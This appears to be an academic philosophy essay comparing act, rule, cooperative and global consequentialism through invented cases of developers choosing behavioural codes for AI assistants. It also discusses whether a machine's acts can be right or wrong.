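Millions of copies of an AI model could distort the ranking in the same way if they counted as members of each new generation. Hooker's later formula leaves out generations that come after any new development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise. *Irrelevant Others* argues that this doesn't solve the problem of Zargon, where the microchips may be ancient. AI is new, however, so the formula does exclude its effects. A rule consequentialist would then rank codes for machines separately from codes for people. The designers' rules belong to the code for people, so people must be able to learn and apply them, however intricate the assistant's own code becomes.

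### Is the best rule for designers "install the best code"?

The second collapse would make all the other designers' rules unnecessary. To see when it happens, let *V*(*c*) be the value of this developer's installing code *c*. The description of *c* includes how she installs it, so L with an outside review and L without one are different options. Act consequentialists say she should choose the option with the highest *V*.

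Let *W*(*r*) be the value of general acceptance of *r*, a rule for designers, holding the rest of the ideal code fixed. Rule consequentialists look for the rule with the highest *W* and tell the designer to do what it requires. Hooker draws the same contrast when he calls rule consequentialism collectivist, because it tests a decision procedure by what happens when everyone internalises it.

The two standards agree if there is only one developer, she does exactly what her rule requires, and her accepting the rule has no effects apart from what she then does. The value of her accepting a rule is then the value of the option it leads her to choose. The top-ranked rule must therefore require an option with the highest *V*, since a rule requiring a worse option would have a lower *W*. So Lyons's argument works in this case, and "install the best code" is at least as good as any other rule.

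Adding developers doesn't by itself separate the standards. If a hundred developers make choices that don't affect one another, the total is highest when each chooses the option with the highest *V*. That may not hold if their choices interact. Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, cites work by Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan showing that each person can be doing the best act given what the others are doing, even though another combination of acts would be better overall.

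Dropping the assumption of exact compliance makes a larger difference. Podgorski points out that the collapse argument shows only that when everyone follows the ideal rule, everyone also does what act consequentialism requires. It doesn't cover a person who follows that rule when others don't. He uses Derek Parfit's example of pacifism. If everyone obeyed a rule never to use violence, the world would be peaceful, and no rule about self-defence could improve on it. In a world with murderers, obeying the same rule could be disastrous.

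Podgorski shows that the collapse returns if we try to avoid such results by breaking ties between rules in favour of the one that would do most good in the actual circumstances. The rule "Follow R, unless others break it, in which case do what is best" does as well as R when everyone complies, so the two tie, and it would be chosen over R whenever somebody didn't comply. Hooker relies instead on his assumption that only about 90 per cent of people accept the code.

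Developers can also break a rule while trying to follow it. A developer who accepts the rule "install the best code" may install a bad code that she believes is the best. *V* measures what the options are worth, given her evidence. *W* reflects how well developers in general would choose if they all tried to follow the rule, so only *W* gives a rule a lower value when developers are bad at applying it.

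The third condition can fail even for a single developer who never makes a mistake. Announcing L and secretly installing M has a *V* of 1,050 if users trust her and she is sure they won't find out. But if users know that she accepts "install the best code", they won't trust her, and she can achieve at most 850. "Install what you announce" has a higher *W*, at 1,000, although it forbids the option with the highest *V*. The same is true if we rank rules by the results of teaching them, as long as users know which rule developers learn.

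### A developer who is better than average

Even without deception, mistakes can lead the two standards to give different results. In another invented case, an outside review of a new system uses 30 units and catches every error, while an error that reaches users loses 300. Typical developers make such an error in one system out of five, so without a review they lose 60 units on average. A more careful developer makes one in only one system out of 20 and so loses 15 on average.

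Act consequentialism requires her to skip the review, since her loss would be 15 instead of 30. A general rule requiring reviews reduces the typical developer's loss from 60 to 30, so rule consequentialists have good reason to adopt it. If the rule has no exceptions, she must have a review too.

Lyons would add an exception to the rule. A review is worthwhile only for developers who make errors in more than one system out of ten, so the rule could exempt everyone else. If developers always knew their own error rates, the amended rule would be an improvement, and it would let the careful developer do what act consequentialism requires.

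But some typical developers will think they are careful. If a fraction *q* of those who claim the exemption are typical, the average loss among them is 60*q* + 15(1 − *q*), or 15 + 45*q*. This is more than 30 when *q* is greater than one third, and the exemption then does more harm than good. The table applies this to 100 developers, 20 careful and 80 typical, with all the careful ones claiming the exemption.

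| Designers' rule | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a review | 3,000 |
| Careful developers are exempt, and nobody claims wrongly | 2,700 |
| Careful developers are exempt, and 10 typical ones also claim | 3,000 |
| Careful developers are exempt, and 40 typical ones also claim | 3,900 |

If only ten of the 80 typical developers, or one in eight, overrate themselves, they cancel the benefit of the exemption. The last row also shows the expected result of "do whatever is best" if half of the typical developers overrate themselves. The developers would all be trying to follow the act-consequentialist standard, but together they would lose 900 units more than if everyone had a review.

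A better exception might depend on evidence that other people can check. Suppose an outsider can reliably tell whether a developer is careful by examining her past record, which uses 5 units. A careful developer then loses 20 units on average, 5 for the check and 15 from errors, which is still less than 30. A typical developer who applies and fails wastes 5 units and has the review anyway. This rule is better than reviewing everyone as long as fewer than 40 typical developers apply. It also brings the two standards closer, since both now let the careful developer skip the review. They still differ on the check, which she would also skip if she considered only her own case.

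The two theories disagree in fewer cases than they seem to, because the careful developer needs some reason to think that she is careful. If she thinks there is a probability *s* that she is typical, her expected loss without a review is 15 + 45*s*. Act consequentialism therefore requires a review when *s* is greater than a third, the same figure as before. Suppose her only evidence is that she feels confident, and half of the developers who feel equally confident are typical. Then *s* should be one half, and both theories require a review. They disagree when she knows something about herself that it would be unsafe to base a general rule on, such as the results of private tests that she could easily have made up.

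The two theories may also agree on questions that the designers' rules don't cover. Smart described a version of rule utilitarianism that judges an act directly by its consequences when no rule applies to it, or when two rules conflict. For example, few people have thought about how an assistant should treat a family that shares one account, so on that version the developer should do what is best. But Hooker's code has a general rule about doing good that limits how much people must sacrifice. That rule might allow a developer to install the second-best code if the best one would ruin her, which act consequentialism wouldn't permit.

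### Why require a review that does more harm than good?

If rule consequentialism doesn't collapse, its defenders have to explain why the careful developer should have a review that uses 30 units to prevent an expected loss of 15. Critics have long said that requiring such a review is incoherent for a theory that selects rules by their consequences.

One reply is that developers who accept the rule do more good, as a group, than developers who try to maximise the good. Law (1999) objects that replies of this kind confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. The table gives developers a reason to adopt a policy of having reviews, but an act consequentialist can recommend that policy and still think the careful developer acts rightly when she makes an exception for herself. Law's objection does not weaken the case for installing L in the assistant, because L is a decision procedure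 and should be judged by its results. The objection is more serious for the designers' rules, which are supposed to determine whether the developer acts wrongly.

Hooker prefers a different reply, which doesn't start from a commitment to maximising the good. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he imagines Sue, whose basic moral aim is to act in ways that are impartially defensible. She thinks that following impartially justified rules is impartially defensible, and that rule consequentialism best explains which rules are impartially justified. If Sue were the careful developer, she could go ahead with the review without contradicting herself, even though she knew that skipping it would probably do more good.

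Law accepts that this avoids the charge of incoherence, but he thinks it leaves the theory without enough support. If we don't aim above all at the best consequences, we need some other reason to let consequences select the rules. Hooker's reason is that the theory fits and explains our considered moral convictions, which Law argues isn't enough. Driver thinks that a sophisticated act consequentialism avoids the usual difficulties about as well as Hooker's theory does, partly because it can treat rules as rules of thumb. She expects his theory to appeal to people who feel strongly that some acts are just wrong. People may feel that about a developer who excuses herself from a check she would want every other developer to undergo, though perhaps not about a single missing review when the risk is low.

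## What changes when several developers choose codes?

The value of one developer's code can depend on which code another developer installs. When it does, both developers can calculate the consequences perfectly and act rightly by the act-consequentialist standard, yet together do less good than they could have.

### Two assistants that have to work together

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes the simplest case. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. If both push, the result is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing.

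Suppose Whiff and Poof are developers whose assistants have to arrange meetings with each other. Each developer can install one of two codes. An assistant with the Open code tells the other assistant what its user really needs, and they look for the best time. An assistant with the Guarded code reveals nothing and works from a fixed timetable. Two assistants with different codes can't agree on any meeting.

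| | Second developer installs Open | Second developer installs Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer installs Open** | 10 | 0 |
| **First developer installs Guarded** | 0 | 6 |

If both install Guarded, both act rightly according to act consequentialism, because if either one alone had installed Open instead, the total would have fallen from 6 to 0. If both install Open, for a total of 10, they also both act rightly. So knowing that everyone has satisfied act consequentialism doesn't tell us whether they achieved 10 units or 6. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" for this reason. He argues that people who together produce the best possible result always satisfy act consequentialism, but that people may also satisfy it when they produce a worse one.

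The same thing happens if the developers choose by expected value. If one developer assigns probability *p* to the other installing Open, Open is worth 10*p* to her and Guarded is worth 6(1 − *p*), so Guarded is better whenever *p* is below 0.375. Two developers who each put the chance at 30 per cent will both install Guarded, and each will see the other make the choice she thought more likely.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who know this about one another, will choose the acts that lead to the highest total, which here means both developers installing Open. Regan agrees that this would be sensible, but points out that act consequentialism doesn't require it. It requires each developer to respond to what the other does, so if one installs Guarded, for whatever reason, the other should too.

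The developers could also talk to each other. If one announces that she will install Open, the other has good reason to believe her, because a mismatch is worth nothing and so neither would gain by lying. An act consequentialist who can make this announcement should make it. Regan's case applies to developers who must choose a code before they can learn or influence each other's plans.

Some act consequentialists, including Peter Singer, have suggested giving each person a share of the credit for what a group achieves. This doesn't help here, because half of 6 is more than half of 0. Regan shows that it also leads to bad choices in larger groups. Suppose a common standard for assistants works once 60 out of 100 developers adopt it, and each developer could produce 1 unit elsewhere. If the standard is worth 110 units and 99 developers have adopted it, the last one's share would be 1.1 units,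 so by this method she should adopt it even though it works without her. If it is worth 50 units and 59 have adopted it, the next developer's share would be about 0.83, so she should stay out, even though her joining would secure all 50 units.

### Choosing one strategy for everybody

The economist John Harsanyi thought that act and rule utilitarians maximise the same thing but make different assumptions about other people. As Harsanyi (1985) explains in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, an act utilitarian takes the strategies of all other utilitarians as given. A rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy and asks which one that should be. In the table, an act-utilitarian developer compares the two results in the column set by the other developer's choice. A rule utilitarian compares only the 10 with the 6, so she installs Open. Two rule utilitarians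 will therefore reach 10 units without having to talk.

But people in the same position sometimes need to do different things. We can adapt a second case from Regan, in which the two assistants need a shared directory and each developer can either maintain it or work on something else. The result is worth 3 units if both maintain it, 4 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. If they have to do the same thing, the most they can get is 3. If each decides at random with the same odds, the most they can average is 3.2, which they get when each has an 80 per cent chance of maintaining the directory. To reach 4, they need a strategy that depends on some difference between them, such as "the developer with more users maintains the directory". Harsanyi can allow this, since both can follow that rule, but they have to know which difference counts.

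Harsanyi defines the correct rule as the one that would do the most good if all morally motivated people followed it. So if the second developer cares only about sales and will install Guarded, the best rule for dealing with such people is to install Guarded too. The case is harder if the second developer is just as conscientious as the first but is an act utilitarian, and installs Guarded because she expects the first to do so. If the first developer assumes that all utilitarians use the same strategy, she will install Open, and the result will be worth nothing.

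### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

Regan wanted an "adaptable" theory, meaning one whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else is doing. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it tells people only which act to do. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also tells them how to decide.

A developer who follows it starts out willing to do her part in a joint effort. She then identifies the other developers who are also willing, who understand the situation and who can recognise one another as co-operators. Next, she finds out how everyone else will behave. She works out the co-operators' best plan given that behaviour, then does her part in it.

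If both developers are co-operators and recognise each other, they install Open and get 10 units. If the second developer will install Guarded whatever happens, the first is a group of one. Her best plan is then to install Guarded too, which yields 6 units and is what act consequentialism would require.

The second step looks circular, because whether the other developer is a co-operator depends partly on whether she recognises me as one, and that depends on whether I recognise her. Regan constructs a decision procedure to show that people can recognise each other as co-operators in a limited number of steps. But two willing developers who mistake each other for non-co-operators will both install Guarded. They will get only 6 units, even though Regan can say that they haven't both followed his theory.

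Developers could make such mistakes less likely by publishing their codes and letting outsiders inspect their systems. These checks take effort, and Regan's definition of an adaptable theory leaves out any consequences of the process of deciding. If the checks used up more than 4 units, two developers who would both install Guarded without the checks would do better to skip them.

Regan's theory also requires something that rule consequentialists won't like. Like act consequentialism, it tells a developer to announce L and secretly install M when she is sure that nobody will find out. This follows because anyone who satisfies the theory does as much good as she can in her own circumstances, as Caleb Perl notes in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*.

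### When the other developer won't follow the ideal code

The table for Open and Guarded also causes trouble for rule consequentialism. Suppose the ideal code requires developers to install Open, because this would be best if everyone accepted the code, but the second developer will install Guarded whatever happens. If the first developer follows the ideal code, the result is worth nothing, whereas breaking it would have produced 6 units.

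This illustrates the ideal-world objection that rules chosen for an imaginary world can do harm in the real one. Parfit's case of pacifists in a world with murderers is the best-known example. Perl adds in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* that even a real pacifist should reject this argument for pacifism, because it leaves out the violence people actually face.

A natural repair is to change the rule to "install the same code as the other developer". But the developers both follow this rule whether they both install Open or both install Guarded. So there is no single answer to how much good the rule would do if everyone accepted it.

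Holly Smith's *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* shows the same problem with three factories on a river. The river stays healthy if at most one of them discharges its waste, while burning the waste is safe but more expensive. Under what seem to be the best conditional rules, each owner burns their waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise discharges it. All three owners follow these rules if two burn their waste and one doesn't, which keeps the river healthy, but also if all three discharge, which pollutes it. Smith argues that rule consequentialists can't say how good such a code is, so they can't rank it.

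A better repair makes the exception depend on whether the other developer accepts the rule. The rule could be "install Open with anyone who accepts this rule, and with anyone else do what is best, given what she will do". Two developers who accept this rule get 10 units, and one who faces a developer determined to install Guarded gets 6. This rule is close to Regan's theory, which Smith thinks may escape her objection, and it has the same difficulty of recognising who else accepts the rule.

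But a ranking that assumes complete acceptance would place a code without the exception higher, because nobody would ever need the exception and learning it would still take some effort.

### How many people have to accept the code?

Hooker avoids this result by assuming that only about 90 per cent of people accept the code. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe the figure as a compromise between leaving room for dissenters and keeping the idea that moral rules are for everybody. Michael Ridge objects that any single figure is arbitrary. He would work out how much good a code does at every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody, and take the average.

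Suppose each of many developers has to work with another, chosen at random. Those who reject the code always install Guarded. The table gives the average value per pair, before subtracting the cost of teaching the rule.

| Rule | Everyone accepts it | 90% accept it | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always install Open** | 10 | 8.16 | 5.33 |
| **Always install Guarded** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
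| **Install Open, except with people who reject the code** | 10 | 9.24 | 7.33 |

The figure of 8.16 comes from the 81 per cent of pairs in which both accept the rule and get 10 units, and the 1 per cent in which both reject it and get 6. Mixed pairs get nothing, though with the exception they also get 6 units.

The exception adds nothing when everyone accepts the code, but it adds 1.08 units when 90 per cent do. If teaching and applying it takes away less than that, Hooker's method and Ridge's both select the third rule. Both methods then require the compliant developer to install Guarded when she knows that the other developer rejects the code and will install Guarded too.

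If developers can't find out who accepts the code, nobody can use the exception, and the methods disagree. Hooker's method selects "always install Open", and Ridge's selects "always install Guarded". A developer gets 10 units if she and her partner both install Open, 6 if they both install Guarded, and nothing if their choices differ. The two rules are equally good at an acceptance level of 75 per cent, so Hooker's method selects a different rule at 90 per cent than at 70.

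Hooker and Fletcher think the choice of figure matters less than it seems, because the ideal code has general rules that respond to actual circumstances. In Ridge's example, trying to convert other people to better moral views seems arrogant where 90 per cent of people already accept good rules, but might be a duty where only 60 per cent do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code can require it in the second case, because it requires people to do good for others up to some limit of self-sacrifice. The same rule could require a developer to try to persuade her partner to install Open, because both installing Open would be worth 4 units more than both installing Guarded. If she failed, the rule would require her to install Guarded. This holds only if no stricter rule conflicts with it. If she had promised her users that she would install Open, she would have to keep her promise unless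 the result was a disaster.

They also object that a code's value at a single level of acceptance can distort Ridge's average. In their example, one code is worth 100 units whether everybody, half the population or 1 per cent accepts it. A second code is worth 323 units if everybody accepts it but −10 at each of the lower levels. The second code has the higher average, 101, so Ridge's method selects it even for a society in which it does harm.

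Smith proposes a third method. The people who teach a code can influence how many accept it, so she would judge each code at the level of acceptance where it does the most good after subtracting the burden of teaching it. She then objects to all three methods because how much good a code does depends on how the people who reject it behave, and they could behave in any number of ways.

The table assumes that the rejecters install Guarded. If they installed a third code that worked with neither Open nor Guarded, the exception would bring no benefit, and the effort of teaching it would keep it out of the ideal code. A developer whose actual partner installed Guarded would then have to install Open and get nothing. Smith sees no principled way to decide what the rejecters would do. A rule consequentialist could give each possibility a probability, as he does with other uncertain consequences,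 but he would be guessing about rejecters in a society that doesn't exist.

### Counting only what people actually do

Perl thinks that rule consequentialists have this problem because they ask what would happen if people accepted a code. He discusses Gideon Rosen's example of a gremlin who would cause a disaster if everyone accepted good moral rules. Not everyone will ever accept them, so the gremlin never does anything. We can imagine a saboteur who would wreck every assistant in the world if 90 per cent of developers accepted a rule to install Open. If that will never happen, she makes no difference to anyone. Yet because of her, Hooker's method would no longer select that rule, so she could change what two actual developers ought to do. Perl accepts that this kind of objection is serious.

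In his own version of rule consequentialism, a rule's value consists only of the good and bad actually caused by acts that the rule classifies as right. The rules also have to be general, so nobody can propose a rule that exempts herself by name.

This version can still forbid secretly installing M. Users trust announcements because most developers install what they announce, and a rule that requires honesty is credited with that trust. A rule that requires developers to deceive users whenever they can get away with it is credited with the gains from successful deceptions, but not with the many honest acts it classifies as wrong. If trust is worth more than those gains, secretly installing M is wrong, even for a developer nobody would catch.

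The results for Open and Guarded are less satisfactory. Suppose that in 50 actual pairs both developers have installed Open, and in 100 pairs both have installed Guarded. "Install Open" gets credit for 500 units and "install Guarded" for 600. The view would favour Guarded because more developers have installed it, although Open does more good per pair. Perl relies on the requirement of generality to prevent such bias towards existing practice, but the two rules are equally general.

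"Install the same code as the other developer" does better than either, with 1,100 units. If it counts as a general rule, the compliant developer should install Guarded when her partner will. But two developers who both install Guarded have also followed it, so it doesn't help them reach 10 units.

Suppose instead that Rosen's gremlin is active and causes a new disaster for every person who rejects the morality of slave-owning Roman aristocrats. On a view like Perl's, he could make slavery permissible, but most people are certain that he couldn't. Perl replies that their certainty isn't evidence, because we formed our moral convictions in a world without such gremlins and can't see how morality would change if there were any. He compares the conviction to the way a pencil in a glass of water still looks bent when we know it is straight.

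This reply creates a problem for Hooker, who defends rule consequentialism by arguing that it fits our moral convictions. If we can't see how right and wrong depend on the consequences of rules, he has to explain why our convictions are evidence for a theory based on that dependence. Perl considers this the deeper problem and accepts that it may have no solution.

### Adding the value of good character

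Jussi Suikkanen has proposed a hybrid theory that gives the ideal code a smaller role. An act is right if it produces at least as much value as any alternative, as act consequentialists say, but some of that value exists only relative to the person who acts. Following the ideal code in a way that shows a virtue is good relative to the person who does so. A character trait is a virtue only if it does good where other people have it too and is also desirable in the actual circumstances.

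Let *v* be the value, relative to the developer, of acting on such a virtue. If her partner is determined to install Guarded, installing Open is worth *v* and installing Guarded is worth 6, so she should install Open only if *v* is more than 6. But *v* is probably zero, because openness towards people who will never return it does nobody any good in the actual circumstances and so isn't a virtue. She should therefore install Guarded.

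Honesty is easier to defend as a virtue, even in a world with some dishonest people. A developer who could announce L and secretly install M would gain at most 50 units, so she should install L if *v* is more than 50. The hybrid can therefore require her to depart from the ideal code when her partner won't co-operate, and to keep to it when she is tempted to deceive her users. Many people would probably want both results from a theory.

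But it gives them only if *v* has a suitable size, which the theory doesn't specify. If *v* is always very small, the hybrid requires the same acts as act consequentialism. If it is always very large, the hybrid nearly always requires people to follow the ideal code. Suikkanen would use our moral convictions about particular cases to decide how much weight each virtue should have. Even then, the hybrid may not help the two pessimistic developers. If each is sure that the other will install Guarded, and *v* is less than 6, each acts rightly by installing Guarded, and they still get 6 units instead of 10.

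## If it was right to install the code, is it right for the AI to follow it?

Suppose the developer was right to install L. The assistant, as L requires, books the last convenient appointment for its user, although a stranger needed it more and giving it to her would have done 5 more units of good. Consequentialists disagree about whether the assistant acted rightly, and some philosophers doubt that a machine can act rightly or wrongly at all.

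### When rule consequentialists say yes

Rule consequentialists judge the booking by the ideal code and have reason to rank codes for machines separately from codes for people. If L is the highest-ranked code for assistants, the booking is right, and so are the nine other acts in which following L means forgoing 5 units.

But the developer can also act rightly by installing a code that isn't the ideal one. The designers' rules presumably require her to choose a code she can reasonably expect to do a lot of good, and L qualifies. Suppose the ideal code for assistants is L with an exception for strangers in severe pain, which yields 1,009 units. Three of the ten strangers are in severe pain. When the assistant follows L and turns one of them away, it breaks the ideal code, so it acts wrongly even though its developer was right to install L. In the other seven cases, both codes require the same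 action, so the assistant acts rightly by following L.

The reverse can happen too. A developer might skip a test that the designers' rules require and still produce an assistant with the ideal code. She acted wrongly, but the assistant's acts are right. On this view, the ideal code is the standard for both the installation and the assistant's acts, so one can be right when the other is wrong.

### Right to acquire, wrong to act on

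Act consequentialists say that installing L was right because it yields 150 units more than M, but that the booking was wrong if a better act was available. Derek Parfit thought people could accept both claims without contradiction.

He made the point about rationality as well as morality. *Rational Irrationality* (2005) retells a case in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational, and begs the robber to kill them. Taking the drug was rational because the threats no longer work, but it doesn't follow that begging someone to kill your children is rational.

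The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a story about two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other might do best to become someone who ignores threats. But Parfit denies that the usefulness of this disposition makes it rational to ignore a threat that comes anyway, when ignoring it will get them both killed.

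In one of Parfit's examples, Clare can save either her own child or several strangers, and she saves her child because she loves him. According to act consequentialism, she acts wrongly. But parents who love their children do more good on the whole than parents who don't, so it would also be wrong for her to rid herself of this love. Parfit called acts like Clare's rescue of her child "blameless wrongdoing".

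The assistant resembles Clare, with L in place of her love. Its excuse may be better than hers, because Clare could have tried to care less about her child, while the assistant had no say in its loyalty to its user. The developer chose that loyalty, and she chose it for the best. So if the stranger complains about losing the appointment, an act consequentialist who agrees with Parfit has to tell her that the booking was wrong and that nobody is to blame for it.

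Some consequentialists would find Parfit's answer incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's view that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it, if only by their own conscience. If Mill is right, an act that deserves no reproach at all can't be wrong. Parfit's answer works only if "wrong" means just that the agent should have done something else.

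### Judging acts and codes separately

Global consequentialists make Parfit's answer part of a general theory that judges everything directly by its own consequences. *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (Ord 2008) quotes the main statements of the view. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith hold that the right act, motives and set of rules are in each case the best ones. Parfit applied his theory to the climate and the colour of our eyes, and Shelly Kagan applied his to atoms and sewer systems.

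On this view, the developer is right to install L, L is the right code for the assistant, and the booking is wrong.

Ord adds that we can't judge a thing without specifying its role. The best motives for Jane to have may not be the best motives for Rochester to try to instil in her. Greaves (2016) makes a similar point in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, that the best act to perform may not be the best act to try to perform.

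The same difference came up earlier, when the developer's training might have turned L into a disastrous code. L was still the best code for the assistant to have, but M was the best code for her to try to install.

### Does the theory ask for the impossible?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roger Crisp, Bart Streumer and Gerald Lang all object that these separate judgements conflict. Global consequentialists tell an agent to use the best decision procedure and also not to do the act that this procedure selects. They also approve of blaming someone whenever it does good, so they might have to blame an agent for following the procedure they recommended, or for deliberately doing the act they required.

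Lang's *A Dilemma for Objective Act-Utilitarianism* (2004) makes a similar argument against act utilitarians who let people decide by methods other than aiming directly at the most utility. He thinks they either contradict themselves about which acts are right or end up telling people to aim directly at that after all. He concludes that a consistent utilitarian must tell people to do so or give up act utilitarianism. An assistant that always aimed directly at the most good would have M, so building one would forgo 150 units.

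The usual reply is that we can give different verdicts on different things without contradicting ourselves. Julia Driver, whose answer the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, thinks we often want separate verdicts. Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, describes a surgeon, Sarah, who kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Even if we stipulate that nobody will find out and that her act has the best consequences, we don't approve of her wholeheartedly. Driver and Hilary Greaves can explain this by saying that she did the right act from the wrong motives.

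De Lazari-Radek and Singer have also answered the objection. Their views on secrecy show how to answer the part about blame, since they already accept that someone who does the right thing may deserve a hostile public reaction. They treat blaming as a separate act with its own consequences. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) also defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency.

These replies work for an observer assessing the assistant, but they are less helpful to an agent who wants to know what to do. In her 2016 draft, Greaves asks whether someone should perform the right act, follow the right procedure or obey the right laws when these differ, but she sets the question aside.

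One way to answer this question is to judge a code and the acts that follow from it only in combination. Streumer (2003), in *Can consequentialism cover everything?*, argues that consequentialism covers only things that belong to a combination that agents can bring about. The developer can bring about two: an assistant with L that makes ten inferior bookings, which yields 1,000 units, or an assistant with M that makes none, which yields 850. She cannot combine the trust users have in an assistant with L with the ten better bookings made under M, so she has no reason to count the inferior bookings as a separate mistake.

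Gitlesen (2016), in *Doing the Best We Can’t*, reaches a similar result from the principle that people are obligated to do only what they can do. If an agent can't both have the best motives and do the best act, it isn't obligated to do both. So if L makes it impossible for the assistant to turn its user away, the booking isn't wrong.

Parfit objected that this makes wrongness disappear. If our motives determine everything we do, then on each occasion only one act is possible, so it is trivially the best. By the same reasoning, an assistant reliably trained to empty its users' bank accounts would never act wrongly. Gitlesen replies that the objection also applies to other moral theories, and that it may only move wrongness from acts to motives. He accepts that psychopaths may never do anything wrong, if moral considerations can't motivate them.

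This is easier to accept for a machine than for a psychopath, because we can still criticize the developer's act. But "can't" is hard to apply to a language model, because its output is usually partly random. An assistant with L might give the stranger the appointment once in a thousand such cases, and it would be strange if this small chance made the other 999 bookings wrong.

In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit now offers a different way to bring the verdicts together, which is to count the consequences that depend on the agent's disposition as well as those that depend on the situation. The trust that comes from being reliably loyal might then count in favour of each loyal act, including the booking. An ordinary act consequentialist would answer that the trust was there anyway, and that one unnoticed departure from L wouldn't have reduced it.

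### Does "the right code" mean more than "the best code"?

Some of the trouble comes from calling codes "right". Ord points out that Pettit and Smith do this, while Parfit and Kagan call motives and rules only "best" and keep "right" and "ought" for acts. If L is merely the best code for the assistant to have, then the theory does not require the assistant to have L, so there is no such requirement for the better booking to conflict with.

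Richard Chappell argues in *Reasons Deflate Global Consequentialism* (2009) that the stronger wording adds nothing. People can reason their way to an act, or to wanting a character trait, but they can't reason their way directly to having the trait. So calling L the right code can only mean that L is the most desirable code, or that somebody has reason to install it. Act consequentialists already make both kinds of claim.

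Chappell also insists that one of these two claims can be true while the other is false. In *Acts and Meta-Acts* (2009), he criticises Streumer for assuming that, for consequentialists, doing an act is equivalent to bringing it about that someone does it. A thief ought to return a stolen paperclip, but it may not be worth the police department's money to make him. Similarly, it would be better if the assistant gave the ten appointments to the strangers, but it isn't worth installing M to make it do so.

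His criticism of Kagan is about how to rank codes. Kagan considered someone who judges acts by their consequences but judges rules only by the acts they lead to. As with Hooker's two procedures, it would be a mistake to only count right acts, so she has to weight each act by the good it does. Kagan thought that she would then be judging the rules directly by their consequences, as a global consequentialist does.

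Chappell replies in *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009) that rules can have consequences that don't come from anyone following them. Suppose a demon will cause death and destruction unless people internalise some arbitrary spelling rule, and he doesn't care how they act. The rule is then an excellent one to internalise, though it may not improve anyone's acts.

A less fanciful example is the comfort that users take in L. Suppose it is worth 30 units, on top of the 1,000 that L's acts produce. The version of M that protects confidences yields 1,020 units through its acts but gives no such comfort. A developer who counted only the good done by each code's acts would install that version of M, while one who counted everything would install L, which yields 1,030 in total. Chappell's criticism therefore damages Kagan's argument but does not refute global consequentialism, because the view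 that ignores the comfort is the worse one.

Thornley agrees with Chappell that act consequentialists don't need the concepts of right codes and right motives. They can say that killing the healthy person was right, but that it is evidence that Sarah is ruthless and so has acted or will act wrongly in ordinary situations. By contrast, the assistant's booking does less good than it could have, but a tester who sees it learns that the assistant probably has L, which is good news about the other decisions.

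Greaves, too, doubts that global consequentialism is better than a theory that simply emphasises how good or bad things other than acts can be. Brian McElwee goes further in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialists should limit their theory to acts and accept non-consequentialist answers to other questions. Someone who took his advice could admire the assistant's loyalty for reasons unrelated to the 150 units.

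### May a machine do what a human may not?

*Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues that what it calls the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false. The thesis holds that we may program an autonomous system to do a certain kind of act in a certain situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly do that kind of act there. This principle is behind the hope that we could avoid these puzzles by programming machines to do whatever a person in the same situation ought to do.

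Their basic reason is that programming a machine gives it a disposition, rather than being a single act. A car that brakes sharply whenever it would otherwise hit a pedestrian may do so many times or never. Other people can also know about the disposition before any such situation arises.

Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. The robots respond to every kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will predictably kill the hostages along with the kidnappers. If everyone knows this, there will very likely be no kidnappings, so it may well be permissible to program the robots this way. But it still seems impermissible for a human operator to order the same response during an actual kidnapping.

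Some invented figures show how an act consequentialist could agree. With ordinary negotiators, there are 20 kidnappings a year and each leads to half a death on average, so 10 people die. The robots kill five people every time, but there is only one kidnapping a year, so five people die. Programming the robots saves five lives a year, although in the one remaining kidnapping they kill 4.5 more people than would die on average with negotiators. If kidnappings fell only to three a year, the robots would kill 15 people and programming them would be a mistake.

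A rule consequentialist would worry about the police departments that predicted one kidnapping but had three, because a rule permitting such robots would leave the forecast to people who wanted the program to succeed. Francis and Karhu's other example, a device that will destroy the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons, depends even more on the forecast. They think programming the device is almost certainly permissible, but only on the assumption that rival states are certain to behave rationally and that nothing can go wrong.

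Francis and Karhu also think that it can be wrong to program a machine to do permissible things. For act consequentialists, M is an example, because a human could rightly do any of its acts, but the developer would be wrong to install M when she could install L.

An earlier argument against the Reduction to Acts Thesis relied on some situations being rare. Talbot and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a small chance of doing harm might be much easier to justify than its size implies, while the value of a benefit falls in proportion to its probability. It would then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing the headaches. A programmer could therefore permissibly instruct a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, if that situation was unlikely enough to arise.

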